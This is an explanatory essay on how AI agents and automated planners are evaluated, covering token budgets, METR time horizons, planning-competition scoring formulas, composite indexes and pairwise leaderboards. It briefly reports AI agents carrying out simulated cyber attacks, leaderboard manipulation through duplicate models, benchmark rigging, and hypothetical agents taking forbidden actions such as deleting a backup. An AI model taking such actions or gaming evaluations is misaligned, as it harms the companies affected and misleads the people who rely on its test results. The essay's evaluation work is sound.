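Several recent studies measured how much agents gain from more tokens. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. With a limit below 10 million, agents would have failed all of these tasks. On software engineering tasks, going from one million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

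AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two longer tasks: a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers did not see the gains stop. Newer models also did better than older ones at the same budget.

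On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget. In symbols,

S(B) = S₀ + g · log₂(B/B₀),

where S₀ is the success rate at a starting budget B₀, and g is the number of percentage points gained each time the budget doubles. If g is 4, a gain of 20 points takes five doublings, or 32 times the budget. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

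This looks very different from Howe and Dahlman's result partly because the institute tested larger increases. Howe and Dahlman compared limits that differed by a factor of two, while the institute's comparisons often span a factor of ten or more. A single doubling may also change little for an agent.

When agents gain at different rates, the budget can decide which one comes first. Suppose agent A solves 30% of tasks with one million tokens and gains 4 points per doubling, while agent B starts at 20% and gains 7:

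| Tokens per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 20% |
| 4 million | 38% | 34% |
| 16 million | 46% | 48% |
| 64 million | 54% | 62% |

B catches up with A at about 10 million tokens. If B's tokens cost three times as much and both agents get the same amount of money, a budget that buys 64 million of A's tokens buys only about 21 million of B's. B then solves 51% of the tasks, and A stays ahead. B would catch up only if the budget were large enough to buy about 130 million of A's tokens. A claim that B is the better agent is therefore incomplete unless it gives the budget and its unit.

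### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the time a human expert needs for the tasks the agent can do. It is easy to confuse with a time limit, but it doesn't measure how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people finish a task in four and nine hours, for example, the task counts as six hours long. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. One can write such a curve as

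p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and the people who do them start with as little background as a new employee or a freelancer. So an agent with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in two hours. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

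METR added GPT-5 to its results in August 2025 and gives it a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

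The human times are less certain than they look, partly because METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed. An average of a planner's solution times similarly leaves out the instances on which it timed out. If a third person gives up on the six-hour task after 20 hours, the task still counts as six hours long. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because most of the errors shift old and new models' horizons by similar factors. That may not hold if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

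Doubling the horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose with task length in the expected way. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. While a model's horizon was between two and 30 minutes, a small improvement could multiply it.

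The token budget also affects horizons. METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens. The AI Security Institute instead capped its cybersecurity runs at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The institute acknowledges that capped runs understate what models can do, but the cap keeps horizons comparable between models.

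The cap also changes the apparent speed of progress. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the institute estimated that horizons doubled every 67 to 91 days with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days with a cap of 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap holds them back more. At the midpoints of those ranges, 79 and 45 days, horizons would grow about 25-fold and 275-fold in a year. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks.

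### Two purposes, two budgets

A tight budget that is the same for every agent works well for comparing them. It keeps the test affordable, stops a developer from winning just by spending more, and can reveal differences between agents that would all succeed with more tokens. Someone choosing an agent for routine work should look at results for budgets close to what they plan to spend.

Estimating what a model could do for a determined attacker requires a large token budget. The AI Security Institute's studies of network attacks found that operators needed no particular technical skill to gain from extra tokens. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the institute paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. A criminal group could easily afford thousands of such runs, so a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens could miss much of the risk. If success is still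 rising at the largest budget a tester can afford, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to misbehave. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of taking a forbidden action in every million tokens. The chance that it takes at least one is then about 0.25% in a run of 2.5 million tokens and 4.9% in a run of 50 million. Tests of an agent's conduct should therefore include runs as long as those in real use.

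A curve of success against budget can serve both purposes, and it doesn't always require separate runs for each budget. If the tester records how many tokens an agent had used when it solved each task, one set of long runs shows how many tasks it had solved at any smaller token count. This works less well if agents know their budget and plan around it. A portfolio planner, for example, may divide 30 minutes among its components differently from five minutes, so the first five minutes of a long run don't show how it would perform with a five-minute limit. In that case, the tester should run the agent again with the smaller limit.

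The curve must also be based on enough tasks, and the institute cautions that its own curves could shift with larger samples. With 100 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so B's two-point lead over A at 16 million tokens could easily be due to chance. A tester with so few tasks should report results with margins of error at two or three widely spaced budgets, and not try to identify the exact budget at which one agent overtakes the other.

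## How should results be combined into one score?

A planning competition produces thousands of results, one for each planner on each instance, and the organisers have to turn them into a ranking. For the first competition, in 1998, the organiser tried a single formula that combined the number of instances solved, the time taken and the length of the plans. *Automating the evaluation of planning systems* (Linares López, Jiménez and Helmert, 2013) reports that the resulting ranking was so far from what organisers and entrants expected that the organiser dropped the formula and picked the winners by judgement. Later organisers also settled the details only after the planners had run. In 2000 they took scientific novelty into account, and in 2004 and 2006 they counted how often a planner belonged to the best or second-best group in a domain. Since 2008, each track has had one formula, announced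 in advance.

### The formulas

These are the formulas for the 2023 classical track. In every subtrack, a planner earns 0 for any instance it does not solve within the limits.

| Subtrack | Points for a solved instance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | Every solved instance earns 1 |
| Satisficing | C\*/C | A plan that costs twice as much as the reference plan earns 0.5 |
| Agile | 1 if T ≤ 1, otherwise 1 − log(T)/log(300) | 10 seconds earns about 0.60, and 100 seconds about 0.19 |

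The optimal score is coverage. In the satisficing formula, C is the cost of the lowest-cost plan the planner found, and C\* is the cost of the reference plan, a known good plan for the same instance. The score increases both when a planner solves more instances and when it finds lower-cost plans. A planner that solves two instances at twice the reference cost scores the same as one that solves a single instance at the reference cost and fails on the other.

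In the agile formula, T is the time in seconds. Each doubling of the time lowers the score by about 0.12 points, whether from 2 to 4 seconds or from 100 to 200. This suits problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, because a planner that is twice as fast on every instance gains about the same on easy and hard ones. All times up to one second earn full points, so finishing faster than that doesn't raise the score.

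Scores in the satisficing subtrack do not depend on how much of the 30-minute limit a planner uses. Linares López and colleagues explain that rewarding speed would push teams to optimise every part of their code. That would disadvantage newcomers, especially those with a new approach who cannot reuse fast components from existing planners.

They also point out that the ratio C\*/C can favour a planner whose plans cost more in total. Suppose planner A's plans for four instances cost 10, 20, 100 and 110, planner B's cost 20, 40, 60 and 80, and C\* is the lower cost each time. B's plans cost less in total (200 against 240), but A wins by 3.33 points to 3.00 because its plans for the first two instances cost half as much as B's. This is a defect if all the costs are in the same unit. But different domains usually use different units, since a cost might stand for steps in one and fuel in another,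 and ratios at least make such costs comparable.

### Why every domain should have the same number of instances

If organisers add up the points, a domain with more instances has more influence on the result. Ionut Moraru and Stefan Edelkamp measured this effect in a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2019 Workshop on the International Planning Competition* (ICAPS, 2019), running five optimal planners on 69 domains from past competitions. The domains from before 2011 had between 5 and 202 instances, so the largest counted about forty times as much as the smallest.

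The planner Scorpion solved the most instances, 1,208 of 2,071, compared with 1,164 for Complementary2. But Complementary2 solved a higher percentage of instances when averaged across domains, 62.1% to Scorpion's 60.1%. Scorpion did better on the older domains, which tended to have more instances, and worse on those from 2011, 2014 and 2018.

The 2023 organisers used the same number of instances in every domain. Moraru and Edelkamp suggest averaging the domains' percentages instead, so that organisers can add instances in domains where the planners are hard to tell apart without giving those domains more weight.

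### How a third planner can reverse the order of two others

In a position paper for the same ICAPS workshop, Jendrik Seipp argued that whether planner A ranks above planner B should depend only on how A and B perform. The satisficing score can break this rule if C\* is the cost of the best plan that any competitor found. Suppose A and B compete on two tasks, and then a third planner, X, joins them:

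| Planner | Cost on task 1 | Cost on task 2 | Score without X | Score with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 10/10 + 10/12 = 1.83 | 5/10 + 10/12 = 1.33 |
| B | 13 | 10 | 10/13 + 10/10 = 1.77 | 5/13 + 10/10 = 1.38 |
| X | 5 | not solved | – | 5/5 + 0 = 1.00 |

Adding X changes the winner from A to B, even though A and B keep the same plans and X comes last. X's better plan for task 1 halves A's and B's scores on that task, so A's lead there shrinks from 0.23 points to 0.12, which is less than B's unchanged lead of 0.17 on task 2.

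Seipp's requirement is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It comes from voting theory, where Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can always satisfy it together with a few other basic fairness conditions. Planning competitions can avoid this limitation because they have costs and times, not just rankings.

A comparison from 2011 shows how much a planner's score can depend on the other entrants. That year's organisers gave the same 280 instances to 27 ordinary satisficing planners and to eight planners in a separate track for multi-core computers. LAMA-2011 won the ordinary track with 216.33 points, and ArvandHerd won the multi-core track with 227.07. In *The deterministic part of the seventh International Planning Competition*, Linares López, Jiménez Celorrio and García Olaya recalculated the scores as if all 35 planners had competed together. LAMA-2011's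 score fell only to 215.51, but ArvandHerd's fell to 210.41. ArvandHerd's original score was higher partly because its rivals in the multi-core track had found worse plans.

Such a formula can also affect which planners teams enter. A research team with two planners might enter only one, because the other's plans could lower its score and keep it from winning.

The first agile track, in 2014, had the same weakness. It awarded 1/(1 + log₁₀(T/T\*)) points, where T was the planner's time and T\* was the fastest competitor's time. A planner that took 20 seconds earned 1 point if it was the fastest, but only 0.5 if the fastest planner took two. According to Seipp, this is why the 2018 organisers introduced the formula still in use in 2023, which depends only on the planner's own time.

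Seipp's most extreme example is the Sparkle Planning Challenge of 2019, which scored each planner by how much it added to a portfolio of all the entrants. If planner A solves one task out of 100 and planner B solves the other 99, B wins. If planner C then enters and solves the same 99 tasks about as fast as B, A wins, because removing only B or only C would barely weaken the portfolio. It is reasonable to measure how much the portfolio would lose without each planner, but this is a poor way to choose the best one. Seipp adds that it penalizes teams for sharing code, since planners built on the same code tend to solve the same tasks. The proposed remedy was to measure each planner's contribution to a fixed set of older planners.

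### Reference plans that do not depend on the entrants

Organisers can remedy the satisficing score by setting C\* without using the competitors' plans. Suppose they already know that the best possible plans cost 5 and 10. Then A scores 1.33 and B scores 1.38, whether or not X enters.

Any fixed reference costs would make the order independent of X, but different reference costs can produce different orders. For example, A would win if both reference costs were 10. The optimal cost is the natural choice because the problem itself determines it.

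Optimal plans can be very hard to find, however, and the satisficing subtrack exists partly because planners cannot find them for many of the larger instances. Organisers can often do better with a program written for one domain, like the few lines of code that solve Gripper, but each domain needs its own program. The 2008 organisers wrote several of these programs and worked out some plans by hand. The 2011 organisers wrote none, so every C\* came from a competitor.

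By 2023, six of the seven new domains came with a solver or with a generator that supplied at least one plan for each instance. Taitler and colleagues found optimal reference plans for most instances, and most of their other reference plans were at least as good as any competitor's. They had to use a competitor's best plan in very few cases. Using those plans could still have affected the order of planners with almost equal scores, such as Scorpion Maidu and Levitron, which finished first and second with 71.9 and 71.8 points.

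### Would another formula have produced another winner?

The 2011 organisers recalculated their results with three other scores: coverage, a time score that uses the 2014 agile formula, and QT. QT compares each planner's best plan with every other planner's, on both quality and the time taken to find it. A planner earns credit for each distinct result that it beats on time and at least matches on quality.

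Most of the rankings were similar, and LAMA-2011 won the satisficing track under all four scores. Lower places were less stable. For example, a planner called PROBE came eighth on the official score but second on the time and QT scores.

The temporal track, where actions take time and can overlap, was different. Its official score is like C\*/C but uses the duration of the plan instead of its cost. These are the results of the four best planners:

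| Planner | Official score | Coverage | Time | QT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE-YAHSP | 126.2 | 136 | 71.7 | 120.9 |
| YAHSP2-MT | 111.1 | 145 | 136.2 | 134.6 |
| POPF2 | 110.6 | 119 | 89.3 | 112.2 |
| YAHSP2 | 99.0 | 137 | 124.7 | 121.8 |

DAE-YAHSP won on the official score, but YAHSP2-MT would have won on each of the others. The organisers write that DAE-YAHSP came second on coverage and QT, but in their figures YAHSP2 was narrowly ahead of it on both. The recalculation does not prove that YAHSP2-MT was the better planner, because the teams knew the official formula in advance and might have set up their planners differently for another one.

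### What a sum hides

DAE-YAHSP's win also hid a gap in its abilities. In three of the track's 12 domains, every working plan needs actions that overlap, such as turning a doorknob while pushing the door. DAE-YAHSP solved none of the 60 instances in these domains, while POPF2 solved 34. The organisers recognised POPF2's success in these domains by naming it joint runner-up with YAHSP2-MT, which scored about half a point more overall.

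DecStar won the 2023 agile track without getting the top score in any domain. It came closest in Rubik's Cube, where it beat all the other competitors but scored 13.0, while LAMA, an unranked baseline, scored 13.2. DecStar earned 28.3 of its 40.3 points in two domains and none in Labyrinth, a board game with a changing maze.

The Labyrinth domain shows even more clearly why a user should look at scores on individual domains. Scorpion Maidu, which won the satisficing track, scored 0.0 there, while the best score, 14.1, went to an entry from the Hapori family that finished seventeenth overall. Someone with a problem like Labyrinth would do far better with the Hapori planner.

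Counting wins by domain, as the organisers did in 2004 and 2006, has its own drawback, because it ignores how badly a planner does in the domains it doesn't win. In one subtrack of the 2023 hierarchical track, a planner called TOAD had the best score in seven domains, two more than the winner, PandaDealer, but solved nothing in three others. A count of wins would rank TOAD above PandaDealer, even though PandaDealer had the higher total score. Which planner is better depends on whether the user can switch to another when the first one fails.

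### Composite indexes of AI models

A composite index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. Its ranking depends on the choice of benchmarks, as *BenchScope* (2026) shows for an index of six. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, gave nearly the same ranking, so whatever they measure counted twice. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leading model to fourth. When all six were kept but the weights were drawn at random, a different model came first in 38% of trials. The top group was more stable, and nine of the top ten models stayed there after MMLU-Pro was removed. An index like this can identify a group of strong models, but it is weak evidence about which of them is best.

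Some comparisons divide each model's score on a benchmark by the best model's score, which has the same problem as C\*. Suppose agent A scores 60% and 40% on two benchmarks, and agent B scores 50% and 46%. After dividing by the best score on each benchmark, A leads by 1.87 to 1.83 in total. If a specialised agent joins and scores 90% on the first benchmark and 5% on the second, B leads A by 1.56 to 1.54. Plain averages would keep A ahead of B, 50% to 48%, whoever else took part.

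The widely used Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine evaluations, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Evaluations with 85% of the weight use absolute scores, such as the share of tasks a model completes, so a model's results on them don't depend on how other models perform.

The remaining 15% comes from AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects. Each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, which depends partly on how judges compare its work with that of other models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and contributes 3.75 points to the 100-point index.

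Artificial Analysis fixes this rating when it adds a model, so later models can't change it. But two models added at different times may have faced different opponents. If the difference in opponents shifted one model's rating by 40 points, its index would change by 0.3 points, which would matter only in a very close comparison.

The research group Epoch AI has a harder problem to solve, because its Epoch Capabilities Index covers models that have taken different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a formula from educational testing:

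expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from all the results at once, then scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

This makes each model's capability estimate depend on other models' results. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and an α of 0.1, which alone implies a capability of about 149. If results from new models raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty to 147, the same 60% implies about 151. The model could then overtake another whose estimate of 150 comes from other benchmarks, even though nobody has retested either model.

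The real effect is smaller, because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that values may shift slightly even for models with no new data. The benefit of this dependence is that the index can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI also publishes a range of uncertainty for each model, which helps readers avoid making too much of a small lead.

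### Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Public rankings based on votes between pairs of AI models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that A beats B with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), where a and b are their strengths. If real votes followed this formula exactly, an AI model's estimated strength would not depend on which opponents it faced, apart from chance.

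With real preferences, adding a third model can change which of the other two ranks higher. Suppose B beats A in 55% of comparisons, so B ranks first when they are the only models. Then C joins, and A beats C 90% of the time, while B beats C only 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the ranking follows the sum of each model's win rates, which is 1.35 for A and 1.15 for B, so A moves into first place. C's results do provide some real information, since A does better against C than B does. But entering ten copies of C would give those results even more weight in the ranking.

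In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how adding copies of one model can raise another's rank, using more than 100,000 votes on 55 models from LMArena, the ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena. For each model, they looked for the model whose copies would help it most, then added ten of these copies to the data. Most models that gained rose by one to seven places, and one jumped from nineteenth to fourth. An organiser can limit this effect by counting near-identical models as one.

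Rankings based on win rates also depend on which models are included. A model's win rate on a task is the share of other models it beats. HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University, originally averaged win rates because its tasks used different units, but its 2025 capabilities ranking averaged the scores instead. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) give the dependence on other models as one reason for the change.

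They also found that cheating is harder with win rates, which is an argument for using them. They calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of the ranking, assuming that training on a task leads to a perfect score on it. The median model would need 13 tasks if the ranking used average scores and 22 if it used win rates. High scores on a few tasks can raise a model's average a lot, but they add no more to its win rate than narrowly beating every other model on those tasks would.

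Another option is to rank model A above model B if A does better on most tasks. Other models cannot affect that comparison, but the results may not form a ranking. If the order is A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two tasks out of three.

### When an average is the wrong summary

Someone choosing an AI model for everyday work will use it for many tasks, and a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another. A weighted average suits this purpose if the weights match the work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets different weights for each profession, based on how often its tasks require each ability. In finance and accounting, for example, long office tasks count for 30% and business knowledge for 25%.

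In a safety evaluation, good results elsewhere do not make up for a severe failure. Suppose two agents each carry out 1,000 tasks. The first fails 30, always by putting a report in the wrong format. The second fails ten, but in one it deletes a company's only backup. Most companies would prefer the first agent, even though the second has the better average, 99% to 97%.

A tester can penalize severe failures heavily, but the penalty can become negligible when the score is combined with others. AutomationBench-AA, which is part of Artificial Analysis' index, tests agents on 657 office tasks in simulated business software. If an agent breaks a rule about what it must leave alone, it gets zero for the whole task, however much of the work it completed. But AutomationBench-AA makes up only 5% of the index, so one such violation lowers the index by less than 0.01 points. Even violations in a tenth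 of the tasks would lower it by at most half a point.

The 2011 optimal track was much stricter. A planner that returned even one suboptimal plan lost all its points for that domain. This was reasonable because an optimal planner guarantees that every plan it returns is optimal, and one suboptimal plan disproves that. The risk was real, since every optimal planner in the 2008 competition had at some point had a bug that produced suboptimal plans. A claim that an agent never deletes files without permission is also a guarantee, so one unauthorised deletion should fail the agent on that requirement, whatever its average score.

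When some failures are unavoidable, testers can report the failure rate in the worst category of task. But this figure tends to be too high, because the worst of many results is partly due to bad luck. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time in each of 50 categories, and the tester runs it 20 times in each. There is a 95% chance that at least one category will show two or more failures, a measured failure rate of at least 10%. The tester should therefore run the worst category again and publish the failure rate from the new runs alone.

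## What did separate tracks do to the field?

Organisers can avoid some of the trouble with combined scores by ranking different kinds of planners separately. If numeric and classical planners have their own rankings, for example, nobody has to decide how many classical problems a numeric problem is worth. But each new ranking needs its own problems, organisers and entrants.

### Three grounds for a separate track

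| Organisers divide by | Examples | Problem with a joint ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of problem | Classical, temporal, numeric, probabilistic, hierarchical | Many planners can't read the other kinds of problem |
| Promise about the answer | Optimal, satisficing, agile | A stronger promise can take far more work |
| Help allowed | Hand-written domain knowledge, a learning phase, several processor cores | The help may matter more than the planner |

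Organisers often split competitions on several grounds at once, which multiplies the number of rankings. In the 2023 numeric track, actions in some domains could change a quantity only by a fixed amount, such as using three units of fuel, while in others the change could depend on several other quantities. The organisers ranked planners on the simpler domains, the harder ones and both together, with separate optimal, satisficing and agile rankings for each. This produced nine rankings for six planners from two teams.

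Differences in human help are the hardest to handle fairly. The competitions of 2000 and 2002 had a track for hand-tailored planners, whose developers could add their own knowledge of each domain. In 2004 nobody registered for it. Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2005), in *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4*, explain that a hand-tailored planner's speed and plan quality mean little unless one knows how hard the planner was to tailor. They discussed this with many researchers, but nobody found a good way to measure the effort. They were willing to record rough figures such as hours worked, but entrants would still have had to study every domain and adapt their planners to it.

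Expert knowledge returned in 2020 with the hierarchical track, but this time the organisers supplied it as part of each problem, for example by specifying that delivering a parcel consists of fetching it, driving and unloading. According to the *Proceedings of the Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Track of the 11th International Planning Competition* (2024), the track tested how well planners could use a given structure. Because all entrants received the same knowledge, the organisers no longer had to measure how much work each team had put into it.

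### Why optimal planners got their own ranking

Until 2004, planners that guaranteed the best plan competed directly with planners that did not. Hoffmann and Edelkamp considered this unfair because the two groups were solving different problems. In most of the common test domains, an efficient algorithm can find some plan, but finding the best one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

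Katz and colleagues use Blocksworld as an example. The simple method of first putting every block on the table always works and moves no block more than twice. To find the shortest plan, a planner must work out which blocks to move only once. These choices affect one another, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

A joint ranking that counts solved instances makes an optimal planner look weak. The planner may find a good plan early and then spend most of its time proving that no better one exists, for which it gets no credit. Comparing only the plans is also misleading, because a satisficing planner sometimes returns an optimal plan without being able to guarantee it. For this reason, Hoffmann and Edelkamp stopped calling satisficing planners "sub-optimal".

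A reader could still easily make the mistake of comparing the 2023 scores across subtracks. Ragnarok won the optimal subtrack with 77 points, and Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing subtrack with 71.9. The first score is the number of instances solved and the second is a sum of fractions for plan quality, so the five-point difference doesn't show which planner is better.

The separate ranking quickly attracted seven systems to the first optimal track. Some used planning as satisfiability, which no entrant had used in 2002. This method turns the question "is there a plan with this many steps?" into a logical formula and gives it to a general-purpose solver.

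The revival depended on how the organisers defined "optimal". *A Survey of the Seventh International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2012), written by the organisers of the 2011 event, reports that "optimal" meant the fewest actions in earlier editions but the lowest total cost in 2008 and 2011. Planning as satisfiability is much less suited to minimising cost, and the survey attributes the shift away from it largely to this change. A separate track can thus protect a method from unfair comparison, but changing one definition can later drive the method out.

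### Fair comparisons and thin contests

New tracks also protect methods that would lose to established planners. The winner of the 2011 multi-core track did not outperform LAMA-2011, which used a single core. Coles and colleagues did not find this worrying, because developers had spent years making classical planners fast, and newcomers rarely beat them in a track's first edition. A joint ranking might have made multi-core planning look like a failed idea.

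The cost of this shelter is that some contests are very small. Taitler and colleagues give these figures for 2023:

| Track | Editions before 2023 | Most recent of them | Entries in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 9 | 2018 | 65 |
| Hierarchical | 1 | 2020 | 11 |
| Numeric | none | – | 6 |
| Learning | 3 | 2014 | 6 |
| Probabilistic | 6 | 2018 | 4 |

Two teams entered the numeric track, and one of them won all nine rankings. Its optimal planners clearly beat the organisers' baseline, but no entrant beat the baseline in the satisficing subtrack. A list of winners would not have shown this difference. In their closing slides, the International Planning Competition's *IPC-23 Numeric Track* (2023), the organisers wrote, "Not a lot of participants but this is a good start". They also noted that the track produced the first public repository of numeric domains, which researchers can use regardless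 of how few planners entered.

In a small field, the organisers are often leading developers who keep their own planners out of the competition. Several approaches were missing from the 2023 hierarchical track for this reason. One of its organisers, Dominik Schreiber, had written Lilotane, the 2020 runner-up on problems whose tasks have a fixed order. HyperTensioN, the winner of that ranking, did not return either. Only SIADEX, the other 2020 winner, took part in both editions, so readers can learn little about progress by comparing the two lists of winners.

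Some tracks disappeared. In 2006, three teams entered eight planners in a track for conformant planning, where the planner doesn't know exactly which state it starts in and can't observe anything along the way. By 2011 the organisers had dropped it for lack of interest, along with a track for actions with several possible outcomes but no stated probabilities.

It is less clear that new tracks drew people away from the old ones. The whole deterministic part of the 2011 competition, including temporal and multi-core planning, had 55 entries. In 2023 the classical track alone had 65. Both figures include variants of the same planner, so the higher number doesn't prove that more people took part, but there is no sign here that classical planning was losing entrants to the smaller tracks.

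### Did ideas cross between tracks?

Many ideas moved between tracks, mostly from classical planning to the others. TOAD, a 2023 hierarchical planner, translates hierarchical problems into classical ones. In the 2011 learning track, the winner learned how to divide its time among existing planners, and the runner-up learned good settings for Fast Downward, a classical planner. Four of the track's eight entrants outperformed the classical planner LAMA-2011. Systems that tried to learn something about the domain itself, such as useful sequences of actions, were less successful. PROST, which won the 2011 probabilistic track, used determinization, which replaces chance outcomes with certain ones, to help guide its search.

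Ideas also moved between subtracks. Some hierarchical problems leave the order of certain tasks open, and in 2023 the organisers ranked planners on these separately from planners on problems with a fixed order. The winners of two of the three open-order rankings first tried to convert each problem into one with a fixed order, so that they could use methods developed for fixed-order problems.

Borrowed methods usually needed changes. *SymPA* describes how Torralba adapted SymBA\*, the winner of the 2014 optimal track, for the 2016 contest on proving problems unsolvable. SymBA\* searches forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the searches meet. This saves a lot of work when a plan exists, because each search covers only about half the distance. If there is no plan, the searches never meet, and one of them has to run out of states. Searching in both directions could then double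 the work. Torralba therefore removed the step that looks for a meeting point and had the planner spend more time on simplified versions of the problem, because a problem has no solution if a suitably simplified version has none.

There is less evidence of ideas returning from the small tracks to classical planning, but some entrants competed outside their speciality. Aries was built for problems in which actions take time and overlap. Its developer warned that the 2023 hierarchical problems were outside its "comfort zone", yet it finished second in one of the six rankings.

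### Penalties for false claims

In most tracks, a planner that fails to solve an instance scores nothing for it. Some organisers also penalise planners for wrongly claiming success. In the 2023 hierarchical track, a planner that produced an invalid plan lost all its points in that domain, and one that produced invalid plans in more than one domain was disqualified. In that track's optimal rankings, suboptimal plans also counted as invalid. The Sparkle Planning Challenge (2018) announced the same rule on invalid plans for its 2019 contest, but its section on prizes excluded any planner that returned a single incorrect solution, so entrants could not be sure which rule would apply.

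A validator catches every invalid plan, so giving no points for that instance would be enough to remove any advantage from submitting one. A heavier penalty pushes teams to fix the errors, which matters to people who will use the planner without a validator.

False claims of optimality are different because organisers can miss them. Suppose a planner makes five false claims in one domain, and organisers have a better plan that disproves only one. If they give zero for that instance alone, the planner keeps four undeserved points. Cancelling its score for the whole domain removes those too. A penalty for something testers often fail to detect has to be larger than the gain from one case. But a single rare bug can then wipe out an otherwise excellent planner's score for a whole domain.

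### A contest for proving that no plan exists

*Unplannability IPC Track* (Muise and Lipovetzky, 2015) proposed a contest for detecting planning problems that cannot be solved, similar to existing contests for showing that a logical formula can't be true. Methods for detecting unsolvable problems can also help an ordinary planner recognise dead ends, which are states from which it can no longer reach the goal.

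Under the International Planning Competition's rules for the 2016 contest, a planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem and had to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". It earned points only for correctly identifying unsolvable problems. The organisers mixed in solvable ones because otherwise a planner could win by always answering "unsolvable". They also wanted some of these to be difficult, to catch planners that answered "unsolvable" whenever their search for a plan failed.

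Wrongly declaring one problem unsolvable disqualified a planner from the whole domain. For a planner that would otherwise have scored nine points in a domain, guessing "unsolvable" on one more problem raised the expected score only if the guess was more than 90% likely to be right. A planner that would otherwise have scored zero there had nothing to lose by guessing. The later rule that disqualifies a planner after errors in two domains reduces this incentive to guess.

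Fast Downward Aidos, a portfolio, won. According to its code release, *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020), each of its three versions proved more problems unsolvable than any other team's planner. One of its new methods gives each state a number, called a potential, so that no action can lower it. If the starting state has a higher potential than every goal state, no plan can exist.

A puzzle from the contest shows how this works. Pebbles fill the three corner squares of a board, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the goal is to clear those squares. A move removes the pebble on (*x*, *y*) and puts one on (*x* + 1, *y*) and another on (*x*, *y* + 1), if both squares are empty. Give each pebble the weight 1/2^(*x*+*y*). A move replaces one pebble with two of half the weight, so the total stays at its starting value of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. Pebbles on every square of an infinite board would have a total weight of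 4, with 2 of that outside the corner. On any finite board, pebbles outside the corner must weigh less than 2 in total, so the puzzle has no solution.

Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Downward Aidos*, reran their planner on the contest problems and compared it with a blind search, which simply examines reachable states one after another. Both used the same preparatory step to simplify the problems. These are some of the results:

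| Domain | Unsolvable problems | Proved by Aidos 1 | Proved by blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebbles on a board | 23 | 23 | 6 |
| A version of Gripper | 30 | 25 | 6 |
| Deliveries with too little fuel | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Sliding tiles | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| All 15 domains | 455 | 263 | 174 |

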